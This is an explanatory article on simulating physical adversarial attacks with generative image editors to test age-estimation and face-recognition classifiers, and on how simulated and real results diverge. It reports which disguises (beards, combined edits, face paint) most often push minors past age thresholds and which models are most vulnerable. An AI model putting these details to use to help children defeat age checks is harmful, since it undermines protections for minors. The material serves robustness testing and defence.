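# Simulating physical attacks with generative models to test deployed classifiers

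## What a simulated physical attack is and what it is meant to predict

Many products use a machine-learning model to judge what a camera records, such as whether a face belongs to a phone's owner, whether a road sign is a stop sign, or whether a person opening an account looks old enough. People who would gain from an error can try to cause one without touching any software, by changing what is in front of the camera. A simulated physical attack is a digital image that shows what such a change would look like. Testers check whether the model errs on the image and hope the result also holds for a real person and a real camera. Generative models, which produce or alter images on request, now let a small team make thousands of these images. Whether the images predict anything depends a good deal on what testers want to predict.

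### A score and a threshold

Age checks that work from a face make a good running example, because their logic is so short. A model takes a photograph and returns an estimated age. The service compares that number with a threshold and lets the user in if the number reaches it. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, write the rule as

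h(x) = 1 if f(x) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise,

where x is the photograph, f(x) the estimated age and τ the threshold; 1 means that the user passes. They set τ at 13, the minimum age on services such as Instagram and Facebook. Shen, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Teenager Fool an AI?*, set it at 18.

Whether a disguise works depends on the threshold as well as the model. If τ is 13, a disguise that adds two years to every estimate lets in a child whom the model puts at twelve but not one whom it puts at nine. A service can also set its threshold well above the legal minimum, at a "challenge age". Ofcom, the British communications regulator, wants services that estimate age from faces to do this, according to a summary by the law firm Wiggin. If the legal minimum is 18 and the challenge age is 25, a 16-year-old whom the model puts at 17 needs a disguise that adds eight years instead of one.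 A higher threshold also means that more adults who look young have to prove their age some other way.

NIST, the US standards institute, defines an age estimator's false positive rate as the share of people of a given age whom it estimates to be at or above the threshold. The lowest rate in NIST's May 2026 results at a challenge age of 25 was 0.017, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. But Shen and colleagues point out that NIST's evaluation does not consider adversarial inputs, so a low error rate is not evidence that an estimator can resist a disguise.

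### Changing the scene instead of the pixels

A physically realizable attack is a change to a real face, object or scene that makes a classifier err when a camera records it. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, stress that the attacker cannot control how the camera turns the scene into a digital image. A digital attack alters the pixels after the camera has captured the image. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) uses a narrower definition, reserving the term for attacks that still work in three dimensions and from various viewpoints. A disguise that works only in a single frontal selfie would not meet that definition, though an age check may take only one such photo.

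Researchers on face recognition distinguish dodging, where the attacker wants the system not to recognise them and any wrong name will do, from impersonation, where the attacker wants to be taken for a particular other person. Sharif and colleagues expected dodging to be easier because many more answers count as success. An attack on an age check falls between the two. The system has to overestimate the attacker's age, but any estimate above the threshold is enough, so impersonation rates from face recognition are a poor guide to how often such an attack succeeds.

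Some ways of getting past an age check don't count as physical attacks under this definition. Children interviewed for *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026), for example, described asking an older relative or friend to sit for the scan. The classifier makes no error in that case, because the face it scans belongs to an older person.

Research on such attacks grew quickly in 2016. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, added faint computed noise to photographs, printed them on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone. With one of their methods, the classifier mislabelled about two thirds of the altered images, compared with a fifth of the clean ones. The same year, Sharif and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames, and three of them wore the frames in front of a camera. They avoided recognition in at least 80% of the photographs.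 Impersonating a specific person worked in 16% to 100%, depending on the wearer and the target. Both studies used ordinary lighting and a camera in front of the subject. To make an attack work from different viewpoints, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, optimised a pattern over many random changes of angle, distance and light at once. The classifier labelled their 3D-printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, and their baseball an espresso in 59 of 100.

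### From design to decision

A physically realizable attack passes through five stages. First, someone designs it, which can take hours of computation for a pattern or a moment for a drawn-on moustache. Someone then makes it or puts it on. A camera records the result, and the classifier turns the recording into a score. Finally, the deployed system, which is the whole product in use (camera, classifier, extra checks and decision rules), makes a decision.

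Fine patterns lose the most detail in the physical stage of an attack, between the digital design and the camera's image. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls the process "virtual-to-real-to-virtual" because the design starts as pixels, is printed or projected, and is then captured as pixels again. Each conversion loses some of the design, and the printer, material, camera, lighting and angle all contribute. When Sharif and colleagues let a simulated attacker alter any pixel of a face, an average change of 1.7 per pixel was enough to fool the model every time. Printing and scanning a pattern changed its pixels by 22.9 on average, more than thirteen times as much. Such small alterations are unlikely to survive printing, so they switched to eyeglass frames with strong, smooth colours.

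A false beard doesn't have this weakness, because even a cheap camera will record it well enough. But a teenager may not apply the beard as convincingly as software paints it.

The last stage can undo a success at the fourth. In face recognition the model names the most probable person, and an operator can require that the probability also exceed some minimum. When Sharif and colleagues added a minimum strict enough to stop every impostor who was not trying, one impersonation fell from 88% to 75% and another from 88% to 48%. Rules about retries push the other way. A 16% success rate per photograph sounds safe, but six independent tries at that rate would succeed about two times in three. (Tries by the same person in the same glasses are not independent, so the true figure could be well below that.)

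Deployed systems may also run liveness checks, which look for a live person, and presentation attack detection, which looks for masks, photographs and replays. NIST excludes both from its age-estimation tests, along with the fallbacks a service offers when the estimate is doubtful. A tester also cannot assume that every product has these safeguards, because Ofcom's 2026 *Report on the use of age assurance* records that some services had skipped liveness detection or a challenge age.

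### Three uses of generative models

People who write about "generative attacks" can mean quite different things, and the difference decides which of the five stages a test covers.

One use is to add a disguise to a photograph. Shen and colleagues gave pictures of people aged 10 to 21 to an image editor, a generative model that alters a photograph according to a text instruction, and asked for changes such as a beard or grey hair with everything else left alone. Sarridis and colleagues mostly drew simple shapes over the face by a fixed rule, but also tried inpainting, in which a generative model repaints a marked region. The choice of method affects the results. Averaged over their models and datasets, drawn stubble turned 20.8% of correct refusals into passes, and generated beards turned 36.3%. Both figures come from edited photographs rather than photographs of children wearing real disguises.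 An editor may alter more than the tester asked for, so a careful design includes a null edit, a control image passed through the editor with no disguise added.

A second use is to produce the attack pattern itself. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Generative Nets*, generated eyeglass designs that mislead a face recogniser. Wang and colleagues explain the general scheme, in which one network generates patterns, a second tries to tell them from real examples, and the first is trained to fool both the second network and the recogniser at once. This is useful because a generator can learn requirements that are hard to state as a formula, such as looking inconspicuous. The same group that generated the eyeglass designs tested its frames physically in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019). Somebody could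 print a generated pattern and use it as an attack, whereas an edited photograph of a beard only depicts one.

The third use is rendering the scene, which means computing how an object or a face would look from another angle or under another light. Athalye and colleagues did this with a conventional 3D renderer, and added camera noise and the colour errors of 3D printing. More recent attacks in Wang and colleagues' survey use neural rendering, in which a learned model does part of the rendering. Of the three uses, only rendering is meant to replace the camera. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can capture the true range of physical conditions without modelling all the physics perfectly, so they optimised over an approximation and then checked it with photographs.

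The table sets these tests beside two that use real objects and people.

| Kind of test | Making or applying | Capture | Model's score | System's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited photograph | Absent | Real for the face, absent for the disguise | Real | Threshold at most |
| Generated pattern, pasted in digitally | Absent | Absent or approximate | Real | Threshold at most |
| Rendered scene | Approximate at best | Approximate | Real | Threshold at most |
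| Physical trial against a model | Real | Real | Real | Threshold at most |
| Trial of a deployed system | Real | Real | Real, though often hidden from the tester | Real |

### Why testers simulate

Researchers simulate physical attacks mostly because real trials are slow. For the physical trials in *Accessorize to a Crime*, three of the researchers each sat for five sessions of 30 to 50 photographs in a room without exterior windows. Shen and colleagues used simulation to apply all fifteen combinations of four kinds of disguise to 329 photographs and ran the results through eight models, producing roughly 35,000 scores, a scale that would be impractical with disguises applied by hand.

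Simulation also gives cleaner comparisons. Two real photographs of the same child, with and without a drawn moustache, will also differ in pose, expression and light. Sarridis and colleagues' paired images differ only in the overlay, so any change in the score comes from the overlay. Testers can also reuse the same images on later models.

An age check exists to stop children, so a valid physical test also needs children to wear disguises and practise getting past a safety measure. Shen and colleagues reasonably give this as a reason for using public research datasets and editing the faces digitally. But it also makes physical data hardest to get for the group whose behaviour matters most. Sarridis and colleagues list a systematic test on real, physically altered faces as future work.

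### Success rates, levels and ranks

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the number of successful attempts divided by the number of attempts. The denominator varies between papers. Suppose that 100 children try an age check undisguised and 20 pass. With false beards, the same 20 pass and so do 40 others, so the attack success rate is 60%. The flip rate, which counts only children whom the model had correctly refused, is 40 out of 80, or 50%. Shen and colleagues use the attack conversion rate, which counts every face that the model first scored as under 18, whatever the person's true age. Nearly half of their subjects were 18 to 21, so some of the conversions may be adults whom the model first scored as under 18 and then correctly scored as adults.

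The sim-to-real gap is the difference between results on simulated attacks and results on the same attacks carried out physically. The two sets of results can agree in level or in rank. Level agreement means that the simulated and real success rates are close. Rank agreement means that the attacks, or the models under attack, fall in the same order of strength in both sets of results.

A simulation can rank attacks correctly while misjudging how often they succeed, or come closer on the success rates while getting the ranking wrong. In an invented example, three disguises succeed 80%, 60% and 40% of the time in simulation. If they succeed 20%, 15% and 10% of the time in real trials, the simulation ranks them correctly but overstates each rate by a factor of four. If the real rates are instead 30%, 45% and 50%, the simulated rates are closer on average, but the ranking is reversed. A team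 that used this simulation to decide which disguise to defend against first would start with the one that works least often in real trials.

The kind of agreement a tester needs depends on the decision. Choosing between two models, or deciding which weakness to repair first, requires only rank agreement. Estimating how many children will get through requires level agreement and the right attack distribution, because the overall rate depends on how often people try each disguise. A steady error in level is fairly easy to correct. If simulation always overstates by a factor of four, the tester can estimate that factor from a few physical trials and divide by it, but this can't fix a reversed order. A matching order is also weak evidence when the list is short, because three attacks will fall into the same order by chance one time in six.

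The ranking of attacks by strength can reverse between digital files and printed images. At the largest alteration that Kurakin and colleagues photographed, the classifier's accuracy on the digital files was 1.0%, 28.4% and 36.3% for three methods of attack, so the first looked by far the strongest. After printing and photographing, accuracy was 60.0%, 49.0% and 36.4%, which made the first method the weakest. With about a hundred images per method, the middle place is uncertain, but the swap between the first and third methods is too large to be chance. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports a related case in which attacks that worked on digital files failed once printed, while attacks built to survive printing did poorly as files, so screening them on a computer would have rejected the ones that worked in print.

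Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the stronger digital methods relied on subtler alterations, which the camera removed. A drawn moustache is not subtle, so the ranking of disguises by effectiveness may well change less when they are photographed than the ranking of noise patterns did. This is an inference from their explanation, and only trials of the same disguises in both simulated and physical form can test it.

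## Experiments that use simulation alone: generated disguises and age checks

Shen et al. and Sarridis et al. both tested age estimators using only edited photographs and found that beards get many faces past the threshold. The editing software may account for part of each success rate, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of how large that part could be.

### Four edits and eight models

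Shen and colleagues used 329 photographs, each showing a clear frontal face. The person is aged 10 to 17 in 168 of them and 18 to 21 in the other 161. The team used Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a commercial image editor from Google, to add a beard, grey hair, makeup or wrinkles, then combined these single edits digitally. They tested eight models, of which five were specialised age estimators and three were vision-language models, general-purpose systems that answer written questions about a picture.

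Their main measure, the attack conversion rate, is a flip rate that also counts adults whom the model had misclassified as minors. Most of those adults are probably close to the threshold, where a small change is enough to flip the result, so including them is more likely to raise the rate than to lower it.

| Edit | Average conversion rate | Range over eight models | Average change in estimated age |
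|---|---|---|---|
| Beard | 47% | 28–69% | +3.6 years |
| Makeup | 37% | 29–49% | about 0 |
| Wrinkles | 27% | 19–34% | +1.5 years |
| Grey hair | 23% | 13–33% | +2.1 years |
| All four | 69% | 59–83% | +7.7 years |

The beard was the strongest single edit on average, but makeup converted more cases than the beard on three of the eight models. Grey hair added 3.0 to 5.2 years to the vision-language models' age estimates and at most 1.4 years to the specialised models'. Beards had more effect on the specialised models, converting 57% of cases there and 31% on the vision-language models. A team therefore can't rely on a ranking of disguises from tests of someone else's model.

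Accuracy on ordinary photographs gave little protection. The most accurate of the eight models, with an average error of 2.7 years, still converted in 75% of cases under all four edits. An older model called DEX had the highest rate, 83%, but this is based on only 41 cases, so the 95% confidence interval is 69% to 92%. GPT-5-Nano had the lowest rate, 59%, with an interval of 47% to 71%. These intervals account only for variation in the choice of faces. An image editor also gives a different result each time it runs, and the team generated only one set of images, so nobody knows how much the rates would change with a second set.

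### Who passes without a disguise

The conversion rate leaves out faces that the model already judged to be adult without a disguise. DEX scored only 57 of the 329 faces as under 18, although 168 were minors. At least 111 minors, about two thirds, therefore passed DEX undisguised. The same calculation for MiVOLO, a newer specialised estimator, gives at least 42 minors, or a quarter. A model that refused only the youngest-looking faces could have a low conversion rate and still let most minors through.

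Shen and colleagues call their measure, the conversion rate, "population-agnostic" because it doesn't depend on the ratio of minors to adults in the test, and they expect it to be comparable between studies. But it does depend on how far the refused faces' estimated ages are below the threshold. In their breakdown by age, single edits rarely moved 10- to 12-year-olds above the threshold, while 15- to 17-year-olds crossed it most often. The same beard tested on the same model would therefore have a higher conversion rate with 16-year-olds than with 11-year-olds. Conversion rates from two studies are comparable only if their subjects have similar estimated ages before editing.

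### Drawn disguises and painted ones

Sarridis and colleagues avoided the problem of misread adults by measuring disguises only on children. Their photographs came from three datasets, with ages of 6 to 12 in one, 3 to 9 in another, and bands reaching up to 13 in the last. Seven models estimated the ages, and the threshold was 13. The four drawn disguises were stubble, a moustache, eye makeup and lipstick. The team wanted rough pictures of what a child could do with a marker or common cosmetics, and did not try to make them photorealistic. (They also used such overlays to train more robust classifiers.)

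They then repeated the test with inpainting by Stable Diffusion 2, an open image generator. The table gives averages over all models and datasets.

| Disguise | Flip rate, drawn | Flip rate, inpainted | Change in estimated age, drawn | Change in estimated age, inpainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beard or stubble | 20.8% | 36.3% | +2.9 years | +6.5 years |
| Lipstick | 9.9% | 8.8% | +1.6 years | +1.3 years |
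| Eye makeup | 4.8% | 9.8% | −0.2 years | +0.8 years |
| Moustache | 2.5% | 15.7% | +0.1 years | +2.3 years |

Switching from drawing to inpainting multiplied the moustache's flip rate by about six and the beard's by 1.7. Lipstick's flip rate fell slightly, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have changed. The beard ranked first with both methods. Among drawn disguises, lipstick came second and the moustache last, whereas among inpainted ones the moustache came second and lipstick tied with eye makeup for last. The two simulators of nominally the same four disguises therefore lack both level agreement and rank agreement, and at most one of them can agree with reality on both.

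The researchers conclude that more realistic alterations can make the models more vulnerable. That is plausible for the moustache, since a flat dark shape doesn't look much like hair. But the inpainted disguise may also have thicker hair than the drawn one, or the generator may have repainted the skin and jaw around the hair. Nearly all photographs of people with beards show adults, so a generator trained on them might add other adult features along with the beard. Lipstick covers a small area and leaves little else to repaint, which would explain why the rate for lipstick didn't rise. A simpler explanation is that drawn lipstick already looks a lot like real lipstick.

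The better version to rely on probably depends on the disguise, because a moustache drawn with a marker looks more like the overlay and one from a costume shop looks more like the inpainted picture. Sarridis and colleagues cite a press report of a child who passed an age check with a fake moustache, but the drawn moustache is the weakest of their eight simulated disguises.

In both studies, language-based models, which answer a written question about the photograph, resisted beards better than most of the others. Averaged over the three datasets, drawn stubble flipped about 3% of cases for LLaVA-1.6, 11% for Qwen2.5-VL and between 16% and 55% for the other five models. Shen and colleagues used three different language-based models, a different editor and a different threshold, and their language-based models also had the lowest rates for beards. This makes it less likely that the ordering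 is due to one particular simulator, although the two kinds of digital picture could still share an error that tests with real beards would reveal.

MiVOLO, the only model that both teams tested, ranked differently in the two studies. It was by far the most vulnerable to drawn stubble, with flip rates of 43% to 61%, but it ranked in the middle of the eight models tested with the editor's beards, which converted 52% of its cases. The comparison is loose because the thresholds, the ages and the other models all differ.

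### Flips without a change in the average

In Shen and colleagues' data, makeup converted 29% to 49% of cases, depending on the model, even though it raised the average age estimate by only 0.05 years. In 74% of model-face pairs, the estimate changed by three years or less. In 11% it rose more sharply, by 5.9 years on average. In the remaining 15% or so, it must have fallen by more than three years.

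The team argues that makeup selectively pushes faces near the threshold over it. The faces that crossed had an average starting estimate of 15.9. But the tester applies the threshold after the model has estimated an age, so there is no obvious reason for makeup to work better on a face because it is near 18. Random variation would produce the same pattern, because rises and falls cancel out in the average, while the conversion rate counts only the rises that cross 18. Some faces also start below 18 only because the model happened to give them a low estimate, and their next estimate will tend to be higher with or without makeup.

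The size of this effect is easy to work out under simple assumptions. Suppose that a model's estimate for a face varies around a usual value a, with a normal distribution and standard deviation σ. The chance that a new reading reaches the threshold τ is

P = 1 − Φ((τ − a) / σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. For a usual estimate of 16.5, a standard deviation of 2 years and a threshold of 18, this is 1 − Φ(0.75), or about 23%. Nearly a quarter of such faces would "convert" after an edit that did nothing. The figure is 40% for a face usually read as 17.5 and 2% for one usually read as 14. If the refused faces were spread evenly between 14 and 18, about 20% of them would cross.

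Two years is a realistic amount of variation. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, ran six age estimators on 1,991 self-portraits by one artist, who had photographed himself daily in nearly the same pose. From one day to the next, the estimates differed by 1.6 to 2.9 years on average, depending on the estimator. If the differences are normally distributed, their standard deviations are roughly 2.0 to 3.6 years. At 3.6 years, the evenly spread faces in the example would cross about 30% of the time, close to the lowest conversion rate for makeup.

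These were separate photographs of an adult, though. An edited photograph keeps the original pose and light, so the estimates could vary less, but even very similar pictures can get quite different estimates. NIST describes a phone video of a staff member in which the estimates vary by a few years from frame to frame, and Hanaoka and colleagues saw considerable variation even while he sat almost still.

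### Counting the falls as well as the rises

Comparing how many faces cross the threshold in each direction would partly check whether the disguises caused the upward crossings, and it needs no new images. If an edit only changed the model's estimate at random, as a second undisguised photograph would, about as many faces would cross downwards as upwards. Shen and colleagues report only the upward crossings, but they plan to release each model's predictions, which would let others count the downward ones.

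The figures that Sarridis and colleagues give for each model and dataset are enough to estimate how often the drawn disguises changed the result in each direction. Drawn stubble moved about 17.5 of every 100 children from refused to passed and fewer than one from passed to refused, a difference too lopsided for random variation to explain. The drawn moustache moved about two of every 100 in each direction, and the average share of children correctly refused stayed at 87.9%, so its flip rate of 2.5% may not reflect any real advantage for the child.

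That average hides differences between models. On one dataset, the drawn moustache cut the share of children correctly refused by 6.2 percentage points for ViT-Age but raised it by 6.3 points for MiVOLO. Both changes are too large to be only noise.

The inpainted disguises also had a net effect, reducing correct refusals by 31 points with the beard, 12 with the moustache, and 6 with either lipstick or eye makeup. Similarly, random variation cannot explain an average increase of 3.6 years from the editor's beard or 7.7 years from all four edits. However, these averages cannot rule out a consistent side effect of the editing itself. If passing a photograph through a generator makes everyone look a year older, the beard's measured effect relative to the untouched original will include that year.

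### What a null edit would add

A null edit, with no disguise added, would measure both the random variation and any consistent side effect, but neither study reports one. This control matters little for the drawn overlays, which leave the rest of the photograph unchanged, but the inpainted disguises and all of Shen and colleagues' images need it.

The idea is familiar in research on image generation. *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) includes it, under the name "composition", among the requirements for models that show how a picture would look if one fact about it were different. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) describes a test that passes an image through the model several times without requesting any change and measures how far it drifts from the original. A study of age checks would also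 need to measure how far the estimated age drifts, because a change that people can hardly see may still alter the estimate.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) shows how much a null edit can affect results, though on a different task. The researchers took 500 photographs and asked an editor to remove one object from each. In a separate run, the null edit, they told the same editor to preserve the content. A vision-language model then judged whether a written statement fitted each picture. When the model answered straight away, removing an object changed 9.4% of its answers and the null edit changed 3.6%. When it reasoned in writing first, the figures were 13.8% and 8.0%. As the researchers conclude, the real edits clearly had more effect than the null edits. But the null edit changed 38% as many answers as the real edit when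 the model answered straight away, and 58% as many when it reasoned first. A tester who had run only the real edits would have attributed all the changed answers to the missing objects.

Those percentages come from a different editor, model and task, so subtracting them from the age-check results would not be valid. But they show that a null edit can account for a large part of a modest flip rate. The 37% flip rate for makeup, with no average shift, is much more exposed to this problem than the 69% for all four edits, with an average shift of 7.7 years.

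An older study of makeup had a comparable control. *Impact of Facial Cosmetics on Automatic Gender and Age Estimation Algorithms* (Chen, Dantcheva and Ross, 2014) used photographs of 151 young women from online makeup tutorials, two before makeup and two after for each woman. It compared each woman's estimated ages between the two photographs without makeup, between the two with makeup, and between photographs with and without it. The last differences were the largest, so the makeup had some effect beyond the usual variation between photographs.

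In a separate set of 53 women, whom the researchers judged to be over 30 and wearing makeup partly to look younger, 57% were estimated to be younger with makeup than without it. The average change, up or down, was 7.67 years. Shen and colleagues cite this paper as showing that makeup increases errors by up to 5.84 years, but that figure is the algorithm's ordinary average error on a different set of 10,000 photographs. The age estimator dates from the early 2010s, and the women were not trying to pass for older. The experiment still shows that real makeup can lower an age estimate as well as raise it.

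### Other changes that editors make

A null edit does not reveal every unwanted change, because an editor that leaves a face alone when asked to change nothing may still age the eyes when asked to add a beard. Shen and colleagues asked the editor to preserve other features in some of their requests, but their requests for makeup and wrinkles also asked for an older look. The editor could satisfy those requests with changes that no cosmetic would produce.

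Recent image editors change parts of a face that they were not asked to change. Ilyosbekov (2026), in *Localize, Don't Beautify*, asked five commercial editing services to make the same changes to the jaw or nose of synthetic faces, without smoothing the skin or altering the person's identity. The typical colour change outside the area to be edited was almost half as large as the change inside it (3.1 against 6.6 on a standard scale of colour difference). One service smoothed the forehead and the skin around the eyes when asked to alter the jaw. Smoother skin might well lower an estimated age, so side effects could hide the strength of a disguise as easily as exaggerate it.

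The services also differed in how much they changed the requested area. For the jaw request, the typical change there ranged from 0.9, nearly a copy of the original, to 6.8. An age-check study that used the weakest editor might have reported that disguises hardly work. Ilyosbekov then kept only the requested region of each edited image and restored the original photograph everywhere else. This cut the unwanted change to almost nothing (0.04) and preserved most of the wanted change. With the same control, an age-check study could tell whether the beard or a change elsewhere in the face had moved the estimate. The experiment is small, with 15 faces in the main analysis and one output per request, but it used services current in November 2026.

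Unrequested changes can also differ between groups of people, which matters for claims about who benefits most from a disguise. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) used three downloadable image editors to make 5,040 edited portraits of adults. They requested edits concerning occupations or circumstances such as disability, and never requested a different skin colour. Two AI models rated the skin as lighter than before in 62% to 71% of the outputs, depending on the editor. The share was 72% to 75% for portraits of Indian and Black people and 44% for portraits of White people. Human raters saw less lightening on average but also found differences by race.

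Some requested edits hardly appeared, and people detected this more often than the AI judges did. Age-check studies may likewise count a disguise as having failed when the image doesn't show it. Shen and colleagues excluded images in which they could detect no face, but they do not report checking that each remaining image showed the disguise.

Sarridis and colleagues used drawn overlays to compare groups, so their comparison avoids this kind of bias. On one dataset, drawn stubble flipped 24.0% of cases for Indian children, 23.7% for Black children and 13.9% for East Asian children. Eye makeup flipped 4.8% of cases for girls and 2.4% for boys, and lipstick flipped 10.2% for girls and 7.8% for boys. On average, every disguise affected girls more than boys, as the paper says, but the difference for the moustache was small (2.0% for girls and 1.9% for boys), and the paper gives no margins of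 error for the comparison.

Even with perfect overlays, one group's flip rate could be higher because the disguise adds more years to those children's estimates or because the model already placed them closer to 13. The remedies would differ, since a model that overestimates a group's ages needs correcting even if no one wears a disguise. Average age shifts for each group would help separate the two causes, but the paper gives them only for each model and dataset.

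### Faces that the editor refused

A commercial editor's failures can also affect which faces remain in the test. Shen and colleagues dropped an image if the editor refused the request or if the output contained no detectable face. This removed 22 images from the beard test, 19 of the 168 minors (11%) and 3 of the 161 adults (2%). Minors made up 86% of the lost images, compared with 51% of the full set. The test of all four edits lost 35 minors (21%) and 8 adults (5%). The researchers write in their description of the method that failures do not appear to depend on age. They write the opposite in their list of limitations, where they give these percentages, and this second statement is clearly correct.

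The refusals could have made the conversion rates too low or too high, depending on the ages of the missing minors, which the paper does not give. It suggests that the rates may be conservative, because the missing faces come mostly from the group that an age check should stop. But including those faces would raise the rates only if they were easier to convert than the others, and the paper finds that the youngest subjects are the hardest to move across the threshold. Including the missing faces could therefore have raised the rates if the editor mostly refused 16- and 17-year-olds, but would have lowered them if it mostly refused faces that looked very young.

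The counts limit how much the refusals could have changed the result. Before any edit, the eight models together scored a face as under 18 in 791 cases. Only 565 of those cases remain in the test of all four edits, and 387 of them (68%) converted. The rate for the full set would be 49% if none of the 226 missing cases would have converted, and 77% if all of them would have. So the combined disguise converts a large share of these simulated cases whatever the editor refused, but the true rate could be further below 68% than above it.

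The drawn overlays avoid this problem because software that draws a fixed shape has no content policy. The problem is likely to recur in tests that rely on commercial editors, and editors with different policies would produce different samples of children. Testers can at least report the age and original score of every face that drops out of the sample.

### Cosmetics, video and complete products

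Neither study tested real cosmetics or costume hair. A teenager may apply a disguise less neatly than software does, but may try several versions and keep the best one. Real lighting and camera angles could also change how the disguise looks, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge.

Both studies used single still images. A system that records video could compare estimates from several frames, which would reduce the influence of one unusually high estimate but help less against a beard that raises the estimate in every frame. Neither study included liveness checks or presentation attack detection. A liveness check alone may not stop a disguised teenager, because the teenager is a live person, but a detector for false beards might.

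Neither team tested a commercial age-check product. Shen and colleagues tested commercial vision-language models, but they asked the models directly for an age. Their abstract describes a critical vulnerability in "deployed age verification pipelines", which is more than their experiment shows. Sarridis and colleagues more cautiously note that a platform may combine the face with other signals, such as account activity, and they leave open whether a wrong estimate would still let a child in.

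Both teams set the threshold at the legal or contractual minimum, which is a simpler rule than many services use. When adding a beard pushed a specialised model's estimate past 18, the estimate typically rose from between 13 and 17 to between 19 and 28. A service with a challenge age of 25 would still refuse many of those faces. The researchers could calculate how many from their existing scores.

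## Experiments that test the same attack digitally and physically

In a paired experiment, researchers score an attack as a digital image, then score it again when someone makes or wears it in front of a camera. The difference between the scores directly measures the sim-to-real gap. Some attacks have worked almost as well on real faces as in digital images, while others kept less than a quarter of their effect once printed.

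Both halves of the experiment need a control, because a camera causes errors of its own. If E is the share of images on which the model makes the error that the attacker wants, the effect of the attack is

Δ = E(attack) − E(control),

and the gap is Δ in the digital test minus Δ in the physical test. For makeup, the obvious control is a bare face. Random makeup is a useful second control, because it shows whether the particular design matters or any makeup would do.

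### Makeup copied from a digital design

Two studies from 2021 tested makeup attacks on face recognition, using models that are now old. In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) recruited ten women and ten men aged 20 to 28. The researchers designed ordinary-looking makeup on a photograph of each volunteer, using one recognition model as a stand-in for the model they meant to fool. A makeup artist copied the design onto the volunteer's face, and the volunteer walked along a corridor past two cameras. Each volunteer also walked the corridor without makeup and with random makeup of similar or greater intensity.

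| Condition | Digital test: volunteers recognised | Corridor test: average share of frames recognised |
|---|---|---|
| No makeup | 20 of 20 | 47.57% |
| Random makeup | 20 of 20 | 33.73% |
| Designed makeup | 0 of 20 | 1.22% |

The digital and physical tests agree well once the corridor result is adjusted for how often the system missed the volunteers without makeup. The designed makeup succeeded on every photograph and in 98.78% of the corridor frames, but the system recognised the volunteers in only 47.57% of the corridor frames when they wore no makeup. The designed makeup cut that rate by about 97%. Subtracting the control instead gives an effect of 46 percentage points in the corridor, against 100 in the digital test, but this understates the agreement because makeup can't hide someone whom the system has already missed.

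The results for random makeup are harder to interpret. It had no effect in the digital test, but the recognition rate in the corridor was 29% lower with it than with no makeup. Each volunteer walked only once in each condition, and at least three of them were recognised more often with random makeup than with none. The difference may therefore be partly due to how people happened to walk, although such variation could not explain a fall to 1.22%.

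People who apply makeup by hand get the colours and positions slightly wrong. In *Real-World Adversarial Examples Involving Makeup Application*, Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2021) imitated these mistakes by blurring the generated makeup while training their generator. The classifier had to tell apart eight colleagues from the laboratory, and the researchers had full access to it. When one of the eight wore the makeup, the classifier did not recognise him in any of the video frames, even though the makeup on his face visibly differed from the generated picture.

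That is encouraging for simulation, but it comes from one attacker and a classifier that could recognise only eight people. Some attempts to make him pass for a particular colleague failed. According to a figure caption, the paper's physical "accuracies" of 84% and 96% measure how often two versions of the classifier correctly recognised the attacker as himself, not how often the attack succeeded.

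### An image editor checked against painted faces

*Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) compares a commercial image editor with real paint. The researchers looked for simple stripes and chevrons that people could paint on their faces to protect themselves from face recognition. They had GPT-5.2 add the patterns to photographs from a public dataset, producing 92 images of 32 people. Three painters then applied three of the patterns to 20 volunteers. The researchers took 1,120 photographs of them, with and without paint, in five poses and at two distances. Ten recognition models judged whether photographs showed the same person.

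The researchers also ran a null edit, which the age-check studies lacked. They used the editor to regenerate the photographs without adding a pattern, and the models still recognised the faces almost perfectly.

| Pattern | Average error, generated images | Average error, painted faces | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.5% | – |
| Random pattern | 12.0% | 5.1% | 2.4 |
| Optimised stripes | 30.7% | 17.2% | 1.8 |
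| Optimised chevrons | 73.8% | 19.8% | 3.7 |

The generated images overstated the effect of all three patterns, but by different factors. Dividing every simulated rate by the average ratio, 2.6, would predict error rates of 28% for the chevrons and 12% for the stripes, but the real rates were 20% and 17%. A few physical trials are therefore enough to correct a simulation only if they show that the ratio is stable.

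The patterns ranked in the same order in both tests, and the researchers present their simulation as a promising way to compare attacks. The random pattern was easy to predict as the weakest, so the comparison between the chevrons and the stripes is a better test of whether the rankings agree. In the generated images, the chevrons were stronger against all ten models, by 43 percentage points on average. On painted faces, they led by 2.6 points, and the stripes were slightly stronger against three of the models. About 80% of that 2.6-point lead came from two versions of one older model, FaceNet.

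The simulation only roughly preserves the order of the models, though the researchers also say that the order generally holds. The rank correlation between the two tests, calculated from the accuracies in the paper, is about 0.4 for either optimised pattern, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. FaceNet was among the easiest models to fool in both tests, but IResNet100 was the third easiest to fool with generated chevrons and the second hardest with painted ones. Someone using the generated images to choose a recognition model could therefore have rejected one of the best candidates.

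Before they used the editor, the researchers had simulated the attack by simply blending the patterns onto photographs, which also underestimated accuracy on painted faces. Average accuracy under the chevrons was 29% with blending (over four models) and 26% with the editor (over all ten), compared with 80% on painted faces. Two simulations can agree with each other and both be wrong because they leave out the same things.

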